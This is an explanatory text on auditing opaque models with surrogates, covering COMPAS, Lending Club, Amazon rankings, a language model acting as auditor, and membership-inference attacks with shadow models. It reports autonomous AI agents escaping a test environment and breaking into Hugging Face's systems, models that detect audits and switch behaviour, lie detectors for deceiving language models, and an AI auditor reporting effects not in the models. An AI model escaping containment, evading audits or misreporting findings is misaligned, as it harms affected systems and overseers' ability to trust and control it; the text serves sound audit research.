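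The auditor's choice of design also affects the explanation. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that copies of an Amazon recommendation model assigned different importance to the inputs even though they were about equally accurate.

### Comparing the copy with what happened

The auditor starts with a file of past cases. Each row needs the inputs, the target's score and the outcome. For the lender, these are the applicant's details, the risk score and whether the borrower defaulted. The file need not be the lender's training data.

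She trains two additive models on the same rows, with the same inputs. The surrogate learns to predict the lender's score by minimising the average squared difference between its predictions and the real scores. The other model, which Tan and colleagues call the outcome model, learns to predict defaults and never uses the scores. Because both models are additive, subtracting their curves for each input gives the exact difference between the models. There is no obvious way to subtract one neural network or decision tree from another.

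Before subtracting, she has to put both models on the same scale, because risk often doesn't rise evenly with the score. In the Chicago police data, for example, the rate of involvement in shootings hardly changed up to a score of about 350 and then rose steeply. Tan and colleagues suggest that a score's owner may have stretched the part of the scale that matters most, or that the audit data may cover different people from the training data. They assumed that a higher score never means a lower risk, and fitted a curve that converts each score into the log-odds of the outcome. The surrogate is then trained to predict the converted scores.

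This step, called calibration, hides any error that affects everyone equally. If the lender doubled everyone's estimated odds of default, calibration would undo the doubling and leave only the differences between kinds of applicant.

The auditor then subtracts the outcome model's curve from the surrogate's, one input at a time. Suppose the surrogate adds 0.9 for people who have been in their job less than a year, while the outcome model adds 0.3. The difference of 0.6 means the lender treats their odds of default as about 1.8 times what the repayment record supports. A negative difference would mean the lender is too lenient with them.

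Some differences will be noise. To find out how much the curves vary by chance, Tan and colleagues split the data at random many times and train both models on each split. If s and o are the average contributions in the surrogate and the outcome model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(s − o) ± 1.96 × √(Var(s) + Var(o) − 2 Cov(s, o))

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two curves move together. Training both models on the same rows helps because an unusual batch of borrowers may then push both curves up, leaving the difference almost unchanged. If each curve has variance 0.01 and the covariance is 0.005, the interval around 0.6 runs from 0.40 to 0.80. With no covariance, it would run from 0.32 to 0.88.

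Each interval applies to one value of one input, so an auditor who checks 40 ages should expect about two intervals to miss the true difference by chance. The number may be somewhat lower because this method tends to overestimate the variance.

A difference too large to be noise still needs an explanation. There may be few people of that kind in the file, or the lender may have kept its model simple where data were thin. The lender's model may also miss a pattern that depends on two inputs together, or use an input that the auditor doesn't have. The recorded outcomes may be flawed too, since past discrimination can affect who gets a criminal record. With loans, nobody knows whether the applicants the lender declined would have repaid, so the outcome model can't directly check how the lender treats them.

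An auditor using a surrogate doesn't have to decide in advance which input to suspect. Many audits test only one or two characteristics, such as race or sex, and can miss a problem with another input.

### When the file lacks an input

Suppose the lender also looks at whether applicants pay their phone bills, but the journalist's file doesn't record this. Applicants who have missed several phone bills get worse scores than the journalist's surrogate predicts and are more likely to default than her outcome model predicts, so both models are wrong about the same people.

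Tan and colleagues test for missing inputs by measuring each model's error on every row and checking whether the two sets of errors are correlated. If the confidence interval for the correlation includes zero, the file probably contains every important input that the target uses and that helps predict the outcome. The correlations were indistinguishable from zero for the Lending Club and stop-and-frisk data. The Chicago intervals either included zero or started at 0.01. Only COMPAS had a clear positive correlation, of around 0.1.

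The test cannot find a missing input that is unrelated to the outcome. If the lender marked people down for their star sign, the surrogate would make errors that the outcome model didn't share, and the correlation would stay near zero. An auditor looking for arbitrary rules should therefore also check whether the surrogate fits badly however flexible its design.

### Two checks against known answers

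Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a rule they already knew. *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) studied how often New York police found weapons on the people they stopped, and proposed a simple score to help officers decide whom to stop. Goel, Rao and Shroff estimated how much each of 18 reasons for a stop added to the chance of finding a weapon. A suspicious object had a weight of 2.6, sights or sounds of criminal activity 0.8, and a suspicious bulge 0.6. Two other reasons had weights of 0.1, and the remaining 13 had none. After rounding, the score was 3 points for the object and 1 each for the sights or sounds and the bulge. An officer would compare the total with a threshold for the area.

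Tan and colleagues used this rule to score 126,457 stops from 2012, then trained a surrogate to predict the scores from 40 candidate inputs. The surrogate recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero. This was an easy test because the rule only adds up points, the scores contain no noise and no input was missing. An ordinary linear model therefore reproduced the scores just as well.

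The Chicago police score was a harder case because it came from a real system. It estimated a person's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender, on a scale from 0 to 500. The city published the arrest data behind it without names. According to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the page that describes the data, the score used eight attributes:

- age at the latest arrest
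- times shot
- times a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for narcotics
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- gang affiliation
- the trend in recent criminal activity

Tan and colleagues' data also had eight inputs that the police said they did not use, including race and sex. The researchers trained the surrogate on all 16 inputs, and it gave weight only to the eight that the police had named. Some of the unused inputs helped the outcome model predict shootings, so they carried information that the score left out. The "known answer" here is only the city's own account, but the surrogate's agreement with it is good evidence that the account was accurate.

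A flat curve for race means that two people with the same age, arrests and other inputs get the same score whatever their race. Average scores can still differ between racial groups if, for example, police arrest one group more often. Tan and colleagues make a similar point about leaving race out of a model. If the training outcomes reflect discrimination, the model can still learn it through inputs that correlate with race, and the discrimination is then harder to find.

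For The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017), journalists fitted a linear regression to the city's data that predicted the scores very accurately. In this copy, scores fell by about 40 points for every decade of age. Being the victim of a shooting or assault raised the score far more than arrests for drugs or weapons, and gang membership had little effect. Tan and colleagues also found that a linear copy did nearly as well as their additive one, with a typical error of 17.4 points against 17.2. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to interpret, reduced the error to 14.0.

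Some officers who used the score understood it very differently. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). In police records, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. The training material for command staff described an earlier version of the model, which counted how often someone had been arrested alongside people involved in shootings. The version in use had dropped that input.

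A copy goes out of date when the original model changes. The police went through six versions of the model before they ended the programme in November 2019, and the last one no longer used gang affiliation or narcotics arrests. An accurate copy of the formula would also have missed one of the main faults the inspector general found, which was that the police did not update anyone's score between August 2016 and January 2019.

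### Lending Club

Lending Club, an online lender that matched borrowers with individual investors, published data on its loans and its risk rating for each. Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011 that had reached the end of their term, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They didn't know what kind of model Lending Club used or what its inputs were.

Here an additive copy had a typical error of 2.60 on a scale from 2 to 36, compared with 3.27 for a linear copy, which suggests that the real model had curves or thresholds. Adding terms for pairs of variables reduced the error to 2.52, and a random forest had an error of 2.48.

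The main finding came from a pair term for loan year and home ownership. Having a mortgage increased the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US subprime mortgage crisis, than for later loans. Both models showed this pattern, but it was much weaker in the surrogate. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have updated its model cautiously and with a delay.

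Hindsight could also explain the difference. The outcome model learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had rated the loans, and a lender in 2007 could not have known about them. The outcome model was also a weak benchmark. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it rated the defaulter as riskier only 69% of the time.

### A language model as the auditor

Distill-and-Compare uses real outcomes to judge whether a rule is wrong. An auditor without outcome data needs another standard, such as medical knowledge for a medical model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do such an audit by itself.

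Liu and Yang started with the records of 19,435 stroke patients from a trial in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model on the earlier patients: logistic regression, an additive model, boosted decision trees and a neural network. They trained each kind once to predict death within six months and once to predict death or dependency at six months, which gave eight models. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in every copy. This gave 32 models to audit, 24 of them flawed.

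The flaws were of three types. The first made the model underestimate the risk for a particular group, such as women who had lost half their field of vision, by subtracting 1 from the log-odds, which would reduce a predicted risk of 40% to about 20%. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that a drowsy patient, for example, appeared to be at lower risk than an alert one. The third added a sudden jump in predicted risk, such as for everyone over 69.

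GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, but it could get only predictions from a model. It made up patients, sent them to the model and studied the predictions, typically in about 12 rounds over 16 minutes. It audited each model three times. The prompt described the three types of problem but didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging GPT-6 Astra's answers before the first run, and a program applied them.

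Each audit had to include a surrogate. Liu and Yang measured its fidelity with R², which compares the copy's errors with how much the target's answers vary:

R² = 1 − Σ(target − copy)² / Σ(target − average target)²

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always gives the average answer scores 0. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates scored 0.976 on average, against 0.959 for an additive surrogate fitted by a human analyst. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42, so a doctor could not understand one at a glance.

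How much fidelity a small copy loses depends on the model being copied. In *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) copied a model of whether commuters at the University of Michigan would switch to a new transit service. A decision tree limited to 10 leaves had an R² of only 0.30. Separate trees for each of six income groups had R² values between 0.34 and 0.80.

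GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of its 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on one model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a disorder of spatial vision, the weakest of the risk factors they reversed. The three audits of each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the result amounts to 23 models out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%.

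A script that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the planted flaws found all 24. They knew which types of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also listed the types of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would detect a flaw that nobody had anticipated. The planted flaws were also fairly large.

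GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 655 (60%) failed, when they had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported jump or group difference had to change the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang examined the failed reports. In 412, the effect was real but smaller than 0.25. In another 79, the model did what the report described for at least 5% of patients, though not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of the reports they could check, described effects they could not find in the models at all.

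Most of the reported problems were sudden jumps, and GPT-6 Astra listed far more problems for the boosted trees and the additive models, which predict in steps by design. The number of problems was therefore a poor guide to whether a model was flawed, with sound models averaging 17 per audit and flawed ones 10. The order was more useful, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But 21 of the 24 audits of sound models also listed at least one problem, so a human auditor would still have to check the first item, which they can do with the same queries and without any patient outcomes.

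In their earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang asked whether an auditor like this does better with the target's full parameters. They trained networks on simulated patients and hid a relationship in most of the networks. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it recovered the relationship in all 39 attempts and did as well from predictions alone as with the parameters. One network was trained on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65, and GPT-6 Astra identified that group in all six attempts, three of them through queries alone. The networks were small, with at most 38,401 weights, but the result suggests that a vendor might not have to hand over its model for a useful audit.

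The stroke study also tested whether surprising patterns in a model hold true for patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight sound models, and Liu and Yang checked them against patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Of the relationships that also held in the training data, 33% held in the later patients, about the same as for a conventional statistical search of the patient records.

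## Why a close copy can still give a wrong explanation

Suppose the lender follows a single rule and approves anyone who has been in their job for at least two years. The journalist has a file of past decisions that also records age, and in that file everyone over 30 happens to have at least two years in the job, while everyone else has less. A surrogate that uses only time in the job and one that uses only age would both match the lender on every case in the file, but the second would lead her to accuse the lender of age discrimination. If she can send queries to the lender, she can tell the two apart by making up a 45-year-old applicant who changed jobs last month. If she has only the file, she can't use any measure of fidelity to work out which surrogate has the right rule.

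The inputs in real records often overlap enough that quite different explanations fit about equally well. This is a large part of why researchers have disagreed about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

### Three readings of the COMPAS records

Northpointe, now trading as Equivant, sells COMPAS to courts and jails. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the software combines their answers with their criminal history into a raw score, which it converts to a scale from 1 to 10. It produces separate scores for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending.

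ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 people whom Broward County had scored before trial. This very simple surrogate predicted whether a defendant's general score would be 5 or higher, which COMPAS labels medium or high, from race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. Its coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend, the model gives a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score. For a Black man with the same record, it gives 25.9%. ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score comes from this comparison, and the figure changes with the defendants compared. If both men had five prior offences, the chances would be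 45% and 57%, a relative difference of 26%.

Tan and colleagues got a similar result with Distill-and-Compare, which compares an additive copy of the score with an additive model of actual reoffending. The copy assigned higher risk to Black defendants and lower risk to white defendants than the reoffending records supported. The two models agreed closely on prior offences, which Tan and colleagues took as a sign that the copy was faithful.

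However, the copy was typically off by about 2 points on the 10-point scale, so it was not close. A linear model and a random forest did no better. Guessing the middle every time would give an error of 2.9 if the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. More data hardly helped. Tan and colleagues found that adding 3,000 people reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, while training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. They concluded that the main problem was missing inputs, which fits their statistical test. They also warned that the reoffending records might themselves reflect discrimination against Black people.

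In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to isolate one part of the formula instead of copying all of it. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violent score as a weighted sum of five things: current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales built from criminal history and questionnaire answers. Only the two ages can lower the score. So among defendants of the same age, the lowest score should belong to someone just arrested for the first time, with nothing else counting against them, and only the two ages should contribute to it.

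Rudin and colleagues plotted each person's raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the points. If the guide were right, the edge would be straight, but it was curved. Along this edge, the general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.033 a year from 33 to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. The violent score fell by 0.205 a year until about 22, and much more slowly afterwards.

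They then subtracted the age curve from each score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that it need not depend on race at all.

This assumes that the contributions are added together and that, for most ages, somebody in the data has the lowest possible value on every subscale. Only Equivant could check these assumptions. Rudin and colleagues had all four inputs to one subscale and 11 of the 14 inputs to two others, but none of the 22 inputs to the subscales on work, education and substance abuse.

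A small gain in fit can also correspond to a noticeable gap between groups. With boosted decision trees, adding race reduced the error on the general score from 0.521 to 0.506. By a rough calculation, a constant gap of 0.25 points between two equally large groups would produce that gain. For a defendant under 33, that gap equals the effect of about four and a half years of age. Race could be a proxy for the missing answers about work and education, which Rudin and colleagues expected to correlate strongly with it.

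### How the same records support all three

ProPublica's regression put everyone aged 25 to 45 in one band, but on the reconstructed age curve, a 26-year-old gets a raw score 0.78 higher than a 44-year-old with the same history. An earlier version of the reconstruction, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), notes that Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger than white ones. If, among defendants in the band with the same history, 60% of Black defendants were 26 and 40% were 44, and 40% of white defendants were 26 and 60% were 44, a formula that never uses race would give the Black defendants an average score 0.16 higher. A regression that includes only the age band would attribute that difference to race. Age could therefore have produced at least part of ProPublica's race effect, although this doesn't prove that it did.

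The additive copy doesn't have this problem because its age curve can take any shape. But it still lacks the questionnaire answers, and Rudin and colleagues object that a copy will use the inputs it does have to make up for missing ones. One question is how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. If Black defendants more often say that it is hard, and the formula counts the answer, a copy without that question will attribute the higher risk to race. Black defendants would get higher scores whether the formula used race or the job question. But the formula may have no race input, so a court that wanted to fix the problem would have to remove the work questions instead.

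The three analyses also address different questions. ProPublica asked whether people with similar recorded histories got different scores, Tan and colleagues asked whether the scores matched later reoffending, and Rudin and colleagues asked whether race is needed to explain the scores. All three findings could be true of the same formula. Rudin and colleagues mention a separate analysis that avoids choosing a single copy by finding, among all the models that imitate COMPAS well, those that rely on race the most and the least. An auditor could report that range.

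ProPublica's most widely quoted finding did not use a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. ProPublica calculated these figures directly from the scores and outcomes, so they are valid whatever the formula contains, but for the same reason we can learn little about the formula from them. Rudin and colleagues found that a score based only on age was just as unequal on this measure.

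The records also contain errors. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the data sets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years, which affects comparisons of the scores with outcomes. An auditor's records also may not match what somebody typed into COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon, who had the lowest possible violence score. They suspect data-entry errors in cases like his, but couldn't confirm this without the formula and the original inputs.

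### What the vendor said

Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, an outside rejoinder on the US federal courts' website, concludes that ProPublica relied on faulty statistics and failed to show such bias.

The company has also complained that researchers misunderstand COMPAS. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, Equivant objected to a claim that COMPAS predicts reoffending from 137 inputs, since most of those questions assess a defendant's needs and aren't used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later put the number of inputs to the violent score at 26 at most. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), a study of the score's use at a jail in New Mexico, still describes COMPAS as turning 137 questions into risk classifications.

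Northpointe replied to the reconstruction that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that the guide was not the place to discuss how the company transforms its variables. Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the guide prints an equation, which practitioners and reporters could easily take literally. They read the reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured. The reply is the best outside support for the age curve, but it doesn't help answer the question about race.

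Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the link between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer, so the original analysis had probably understated it.

The company also said that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Defendants do not have this access. In Wisconsin, a report that includes a COMPAS score has to warn the court that the company has withheld how the score weighs its factors. According to Rudin and colleagues, by 2020 the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

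### Five copies of Amazon's rankings

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, collected product listings from Amazon and trained a random forest to predict how Amazon would rank them. The paper *Rule of Thumb* repeated this audit with five models. One was a random forest with The Markup's settings, one was a random forest with standard settings, and three were versions of logistic regression. All five matched Amazon on 69% to 72% of test cases.

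They explained the copies with SHAP, a widely used tool that changes a case's inputs and measures how much the prediction moves. In The Markup's forest, the most important factor was whether Amazon owned the brand, followed by product reviews. In other copies, brand ownership stayed first but the order of the other factors changed. A journalist could therefore defend the claim that Amazon's own brands do better, but if she also published the ranking of the other factors, Amazon could train an equally accurate copy that ranked them differently.

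Two copies that each match Amazon on 69% of cases may agree with each other on as few as 38%, so they could work very differently. Higher fidelity would limit these differences, but in the opening example two rules were still possible at 100% fidelity.

The researchers propose an explanation method, also called Rule of Thumb, that does not need an opaque copy. It fits an additive model, with one contribution per input, to the target's recorded answers. Training hides a different random selection of inputs each time, so that the sum gives a sensible estimate whichever inputs are present. The method treats an input as important if learning its value should change one's prediction a lot. On the Amazon data, it also ranked the brand as most important, but it gave considerable weight to whether Amazon was the seller, which the explanations of the copies had not highlighted.

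The additive model fitted to the target's answers is itself a copy, much like the one Tan and colleagues used for COMPAS, although the researchers present the method as auditing without one. The method avoids the choice among opaque copies and the extra error from explaining one of them. It has no terms for pairs of inputs, and it measures how well inputs predict the target's answers, not whether they cause them. If Amazon ranked products only by delivery speed, and products it sold itself arrived faster, the method would still rate the seller as important. The researchers note that the EU's Digital Markets Act does not strictly require proof of a causal link, so evidence of prediction may be enough for a regulator who suspects that Amazon favours itself.

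The two kinds of explanation gave different results in an experiment on diabetes records. The researchers altered the records so that age had no correlation with diabetes, then trained a model on them. SHAP still gave age some importance, and Rule of Thumb gave it almost none. The researchers count this as an error by SHAP, which is fair if the aim is to learn about diabetes. But a model can respond to an input that is useless for prediction. An auditor who wants to know whether changing an applicant's age would change the lender's answer needs a method like SHAP, which examines how the model responds to its inputs.

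### The right model and the wrong people

Even a perfect copy can mislead an auditor who tests it on the wrong people. Suppose the lender approves everyone who earns more than 30,000, and 60% of the men and 60% of the women who apply earn that much, so it approves both at the same rate. An auditor who doesn't know who applies makes up test applicants from national statistics, in which 70% of men and 50% of women earn more than 30,000. The auditor then reports a gap of 20 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates.

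Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) proved in *P2NIA* that the error in the measured gap can be as large as the distance between the lender's customers and the auditor's sample, which is the biggest difference in the share that any one type of case makes up. If some type of applicant makes up 30% of the lender's customers and 20% of the auditor's sample, the measured gap could be wrong by 10 points or more.

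They also measured the problem on real data, using a model trained on California records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They compared how often it predicted the higher income for men and for women. The true gap was 0.01, but measurements using people from another state were wrong by 0.13 on average. By their reading of the 80% rule, a common test for discrimination, the largest gap usually tolerated is 0.2. With data from any of six states, including Utah and Wyoming, an auditor would have reached the wrong conclusion.

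One proposed remedy is for the platform to supply data about its own customers. The auditor specifies a group of interest and a number of records. The platform runs its model on customers in that group, then hands over either a deliberately noisy version of the results or synthetic records with the same patterns, using differential privacy to protect the customers. The auditor gets data on the right population without seeing anyone's real record. However, the platform prepares all the evidence, so the scheme works only if the platform is honest.

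### A cleaner system for the auditor

A platform can try to detect when it is being audited and change its behaviour to pass. Tools such as SHAP make this easier because they send the target altered records, many of which look nothing like real customers. *Rule of Thumb* recreated a known trick of this kind in models for credit scoring and for predicting reoffending. The models used gender or race on real records, but switched to a meaningless invented input when a record looked artificial. In ten experiments, SHAP and a similar tool called LIME ranked the hidden attribute as most important in at most 5% of explanations, with one exception that was still below 50%. The paper's own method, which uses only real records, identified it at least 89% of the time.

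Real records don't help if the platform recognises the auditor's account or returns somebody else's answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor could detect such a swap. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and, for each query, chose a substitute case that the classifier would give the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They then trained a detector to tell honest answers from swapped ones.

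When the detector saw only the final answer, it did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Given one honest and one swapped answer, it identified the swapped one about 50% of the time. On average, access to the raw score behind the answer added 8 percentage points, the last internal layer added 6 and the first added 5, for a total of roughly 70%. These classifiers had only five inputs, and nobody was also faking the internal layers, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder than faking an answer.

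An auditor who can't inspect the model's internals could compare the decisions real customers received with the model's answers to similar test cases. A large difference would be a warning, although an update to the model might also cause it.

### When a fairness question needs no copy

A gap between two groups is a single number, so estimating it often takes far fewer queries than copying the model. An auditor who submits 1,000 typical applications from each group can measure the difference in approval rates to within about 4 percentage points, however complicated the lender's model is.

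Choosing the queries well can cut the number further. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better a model ranks cases for one group than for another, such as comments about men and comments about women. The method starts with a few of the target's answers. Among all the surrogates consistent with those answers, it looks for the one with the largest gap between the groups and the one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The method then queries the target on the cases where these two surrogates disagree most, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

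On a hate-speech detector with a strong bias added, the method came within 0.02 of the true gap after an average of 144 queries. Ordinary sampling, balanced across groups, needed 5,956. Hartmann and colleagues found that a surrogate needed roughly 500 to 750 queries before it could reliably mimic the target. The audit could finish before then because it only needs the surrogates to help choose which cases to query.

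The savings were smaller on a more realistic target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini guessing people's professions from short biographies. The method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, and 148 instead of 212 with a looser tolerance of 0.05. In both studies the auditor already had about 50,000 texts with the correct answers and the group each person belonged to, which is often the expensive part of an audit. Measuring a gap also doesn't show which input is responsible for it, so an auditor who wants to know that still has to build copies, or vary one input at a time if the platform allows queries.

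Goyal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about access. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, and separate networks that estimated each gap from the classifier's answers to 4 to 100 queries. For all but the smallest estimating networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

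Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on conversations with four open language models that had sometimes followed instructions to deceive. Given one lie and one honest reply, detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's internal layers picked out the lie about 90% of the time. With access to the layer nearest the output, 100 conversations were enough to reach 92%, and access to deeper layers added almost nothing. With full access and all the data, the detectors reached 99% on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged only 67% on other kinds. More access or more data sometimes made them worse on the other kinds.

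Goyal and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should decide on auditors' access, data and computing power together, based on what the audit is meant to find. They describe a recent case in which auditors got little of any of these. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

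## How shadow models reveal who was in the training data

Shadow models can help an investigator identify members of a hidden model's training data because the investigator knows which records trained the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues devised a procedure with several steps, and later researchers found ways to simplify most of them.

### One hospital record, step by step

Suppose a hospital sells access to a model that predicts which of 100 procedures a patient will have, based on age, diagnoses and other details of the stay. Daniel Reyes, who had his gallbladder removed there, suspects that the hospital trained the model on his record without asking him. He gives an investigator a copy of the record.

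The investigator starts by collecting data like the hospital's. He gets 40,000 discharge records from other hospitals, with the same inputs and the procedure each patient had.

He then trains ten shadow models. For each one, he draws 20,000 records at random, trains on 10,000 of them and sets the rest aside. The same record can appear in the training data of several shadow models. He copies the hospital's training method as closely as he can, for example by using the same cloud service.

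Next, he sends each shadow model all 20,000 of its records and saves the answers. Each answer is a list of 100 probabilities, one per procedure. He labels an answer "in" if the shadow model trained on that record and "out" if it did not. He ends up with 200,000 labelled answers from the ten models.

He uses these to train a classifier, which Shokri and colleagues call the attack model, to predict the label from the list of probabilities. He trains a separate one for each procedure, because a model may be more confident about some procedures than others. Suppose 2,000 of the answers are for patients who had their gallbladder removed, 1,000 labelled "in" and 1,000 labelled "out". The shadow models gave the correct procedure a probability above 0.9 for 600 of the members and 150 of the non-members. Members account for 80% of these 750 answers, so the attack model learns to give such an answer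 an 80% chance of being "in". A real attack model would also use the other 99 probabilities, which may be spread differently for members.

Finally, the investigator sends Reyes's record to the hospital's model once. The model returns 0.93 for gallbladder removal, and the attack model gives an 80% chance that Reyes is a member. The 80% figure assumes even odds before the test, because half of the answers in the attack model's training data came from members.

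### Where the shadow data come from

An investigator may not be able to get 40,000 real records, so Shokri and colleagues tested three substitutes.

Shadow models can be trained on real data that contain errors. The researchers simulated this by replacing some entries with random values in records of which places people in Bangkok had visited. With clean data, 67.8% of the people the attack flagged were in the target model's training data. This fell to 66.6% when 10% of the entries were random and to 61.3% when 20% were.

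Published statistics are another substitute. If the investigator knows such details as what share of patients are over 70 or have diabetes, he can invent patients by drawing each detail separately. This loses the connections between details, so some invented patients will have implausible combinations, such as a newborn with a hip replacement. Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, point out that he could restore some of the connections if he also knew, for example, how often certain diseases occur together.

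The third source of shadow data is the target model itself. The investigator picks a procedure, invents a random patient and runs the patient's record through the hospital's model. He then changes some of the details at random, runs the record again, and keeps the changes if the probability of the chosen procedure has gone up. When the changes stop helping, he alters fewer details at a time. Once the model is confident enough, he can add the invented patient to his shadow data. The reasoning is that records the model classifies with confidence probably resemble the records it was trained on.

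Generating synthetic records by querying the target model needs no prior knowledge of the training data, but it takes a lot of queries. Shokri and colleagues generated 30,000 synthetic shoppers, which would have taken about 4.7 million queries at the average of 156 per record. They doubted that the method would work for detailed images, which have too many possible inputs to search. Truex and colleagues suggest saving queries by generating more records close to each one the target classifies confidently, and giving them the same label without querying the target again.

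### What the 2016 results mean

Shokri and colleagues reported a median attack accuracy of 94% against Google's shopping models and 74% against Amazon's. Half of the records in every test came from the training data, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

The reported accuracy is actually precision, the share of records flagged as training data that really were. Each figure is the median of 100 precision values, one for each shopping style the models could predict. Amazon's 74% was for its default settings, and it rose to 84% with more passes over the training data.

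They also reported 90% accuracy against Google with wholly synthetic shadow data. This figure is also precision, so it does not reflect a large drop in how many members the attack found. The table shows the results for the Google shopping model. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the tests had equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Shadow data | Precision | Members flagged, per 1,000 | Non-members flagged, per 1,000 |
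|---|---|---|---|
| Real shopping records | 93.5% | 994 | 69 |
| Invented from statistics | 79.5% | 991 | 256 |
| Invented by querying the target | 89.6% | 526 | 61 |

The attack correctly classified 96% of people, members and non-members together, when the shadow models were trained on real data, and 73% when they were trained on data generated by querying the target. With the generated data, its precision was below 10% for a few shopping styles that were rare in the target's training data, because the search could not easily generate realistic shoppers of those types.

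The study's medical example was a Google model trained on 10,000 hospital stays in Texas to predict which of 100 procedures was a patient's main one. The researchers described their attack as over 70% accurate. Its precision was above 70% for half of the procedures and 65.7% overall.

These results are dated. Google closed the service in 2018, and the target models were each trained on only 10,000 records. But the study showed that a company could expose its customers' records just by letting people use its model.

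### Why models treat members differently

Overfitting explains much of the difference, as Google's shopping and census models showed. The *ML-Leaks* attack found 95% of the members with 95% precision on an image model that was 78 percentage points more accurate on its training records than on others. The attack also became more successful as the researchers trained a model for more passes over the same data.

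The attack also tends to work better on models with more possible answers. Truex and colleagues attacked decision trees trained on shopping records, and correctly judged whether a person was in the training data 82% of the time when the trees sorted shoppers into 10 styles and 96% when they sorted them into 100. With more answers, the model has to draw more borders between cases, so each training record is more likely to shift a border. Having few answers does not fully protect people, since the attack was still right 60% of the time on a tree that gave only two answers, about income.

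The attack also works better when the examples within a category vary more. Two of the image collections in the same study had 10 categories each, but the attack correctly judged 62% of the handwritten digits and 90% of the photographs of animals and vehicles. One handwritten 7 looks much like another, so whether a particular one is in the training data makes little difference to the model.

Rare records are the hardest to hide. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a precise definition of what it means for a training algorithm to memorise the answer for a record:

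memorisation = P(right on the record, trained with it) − P(right on the record, trained without it)

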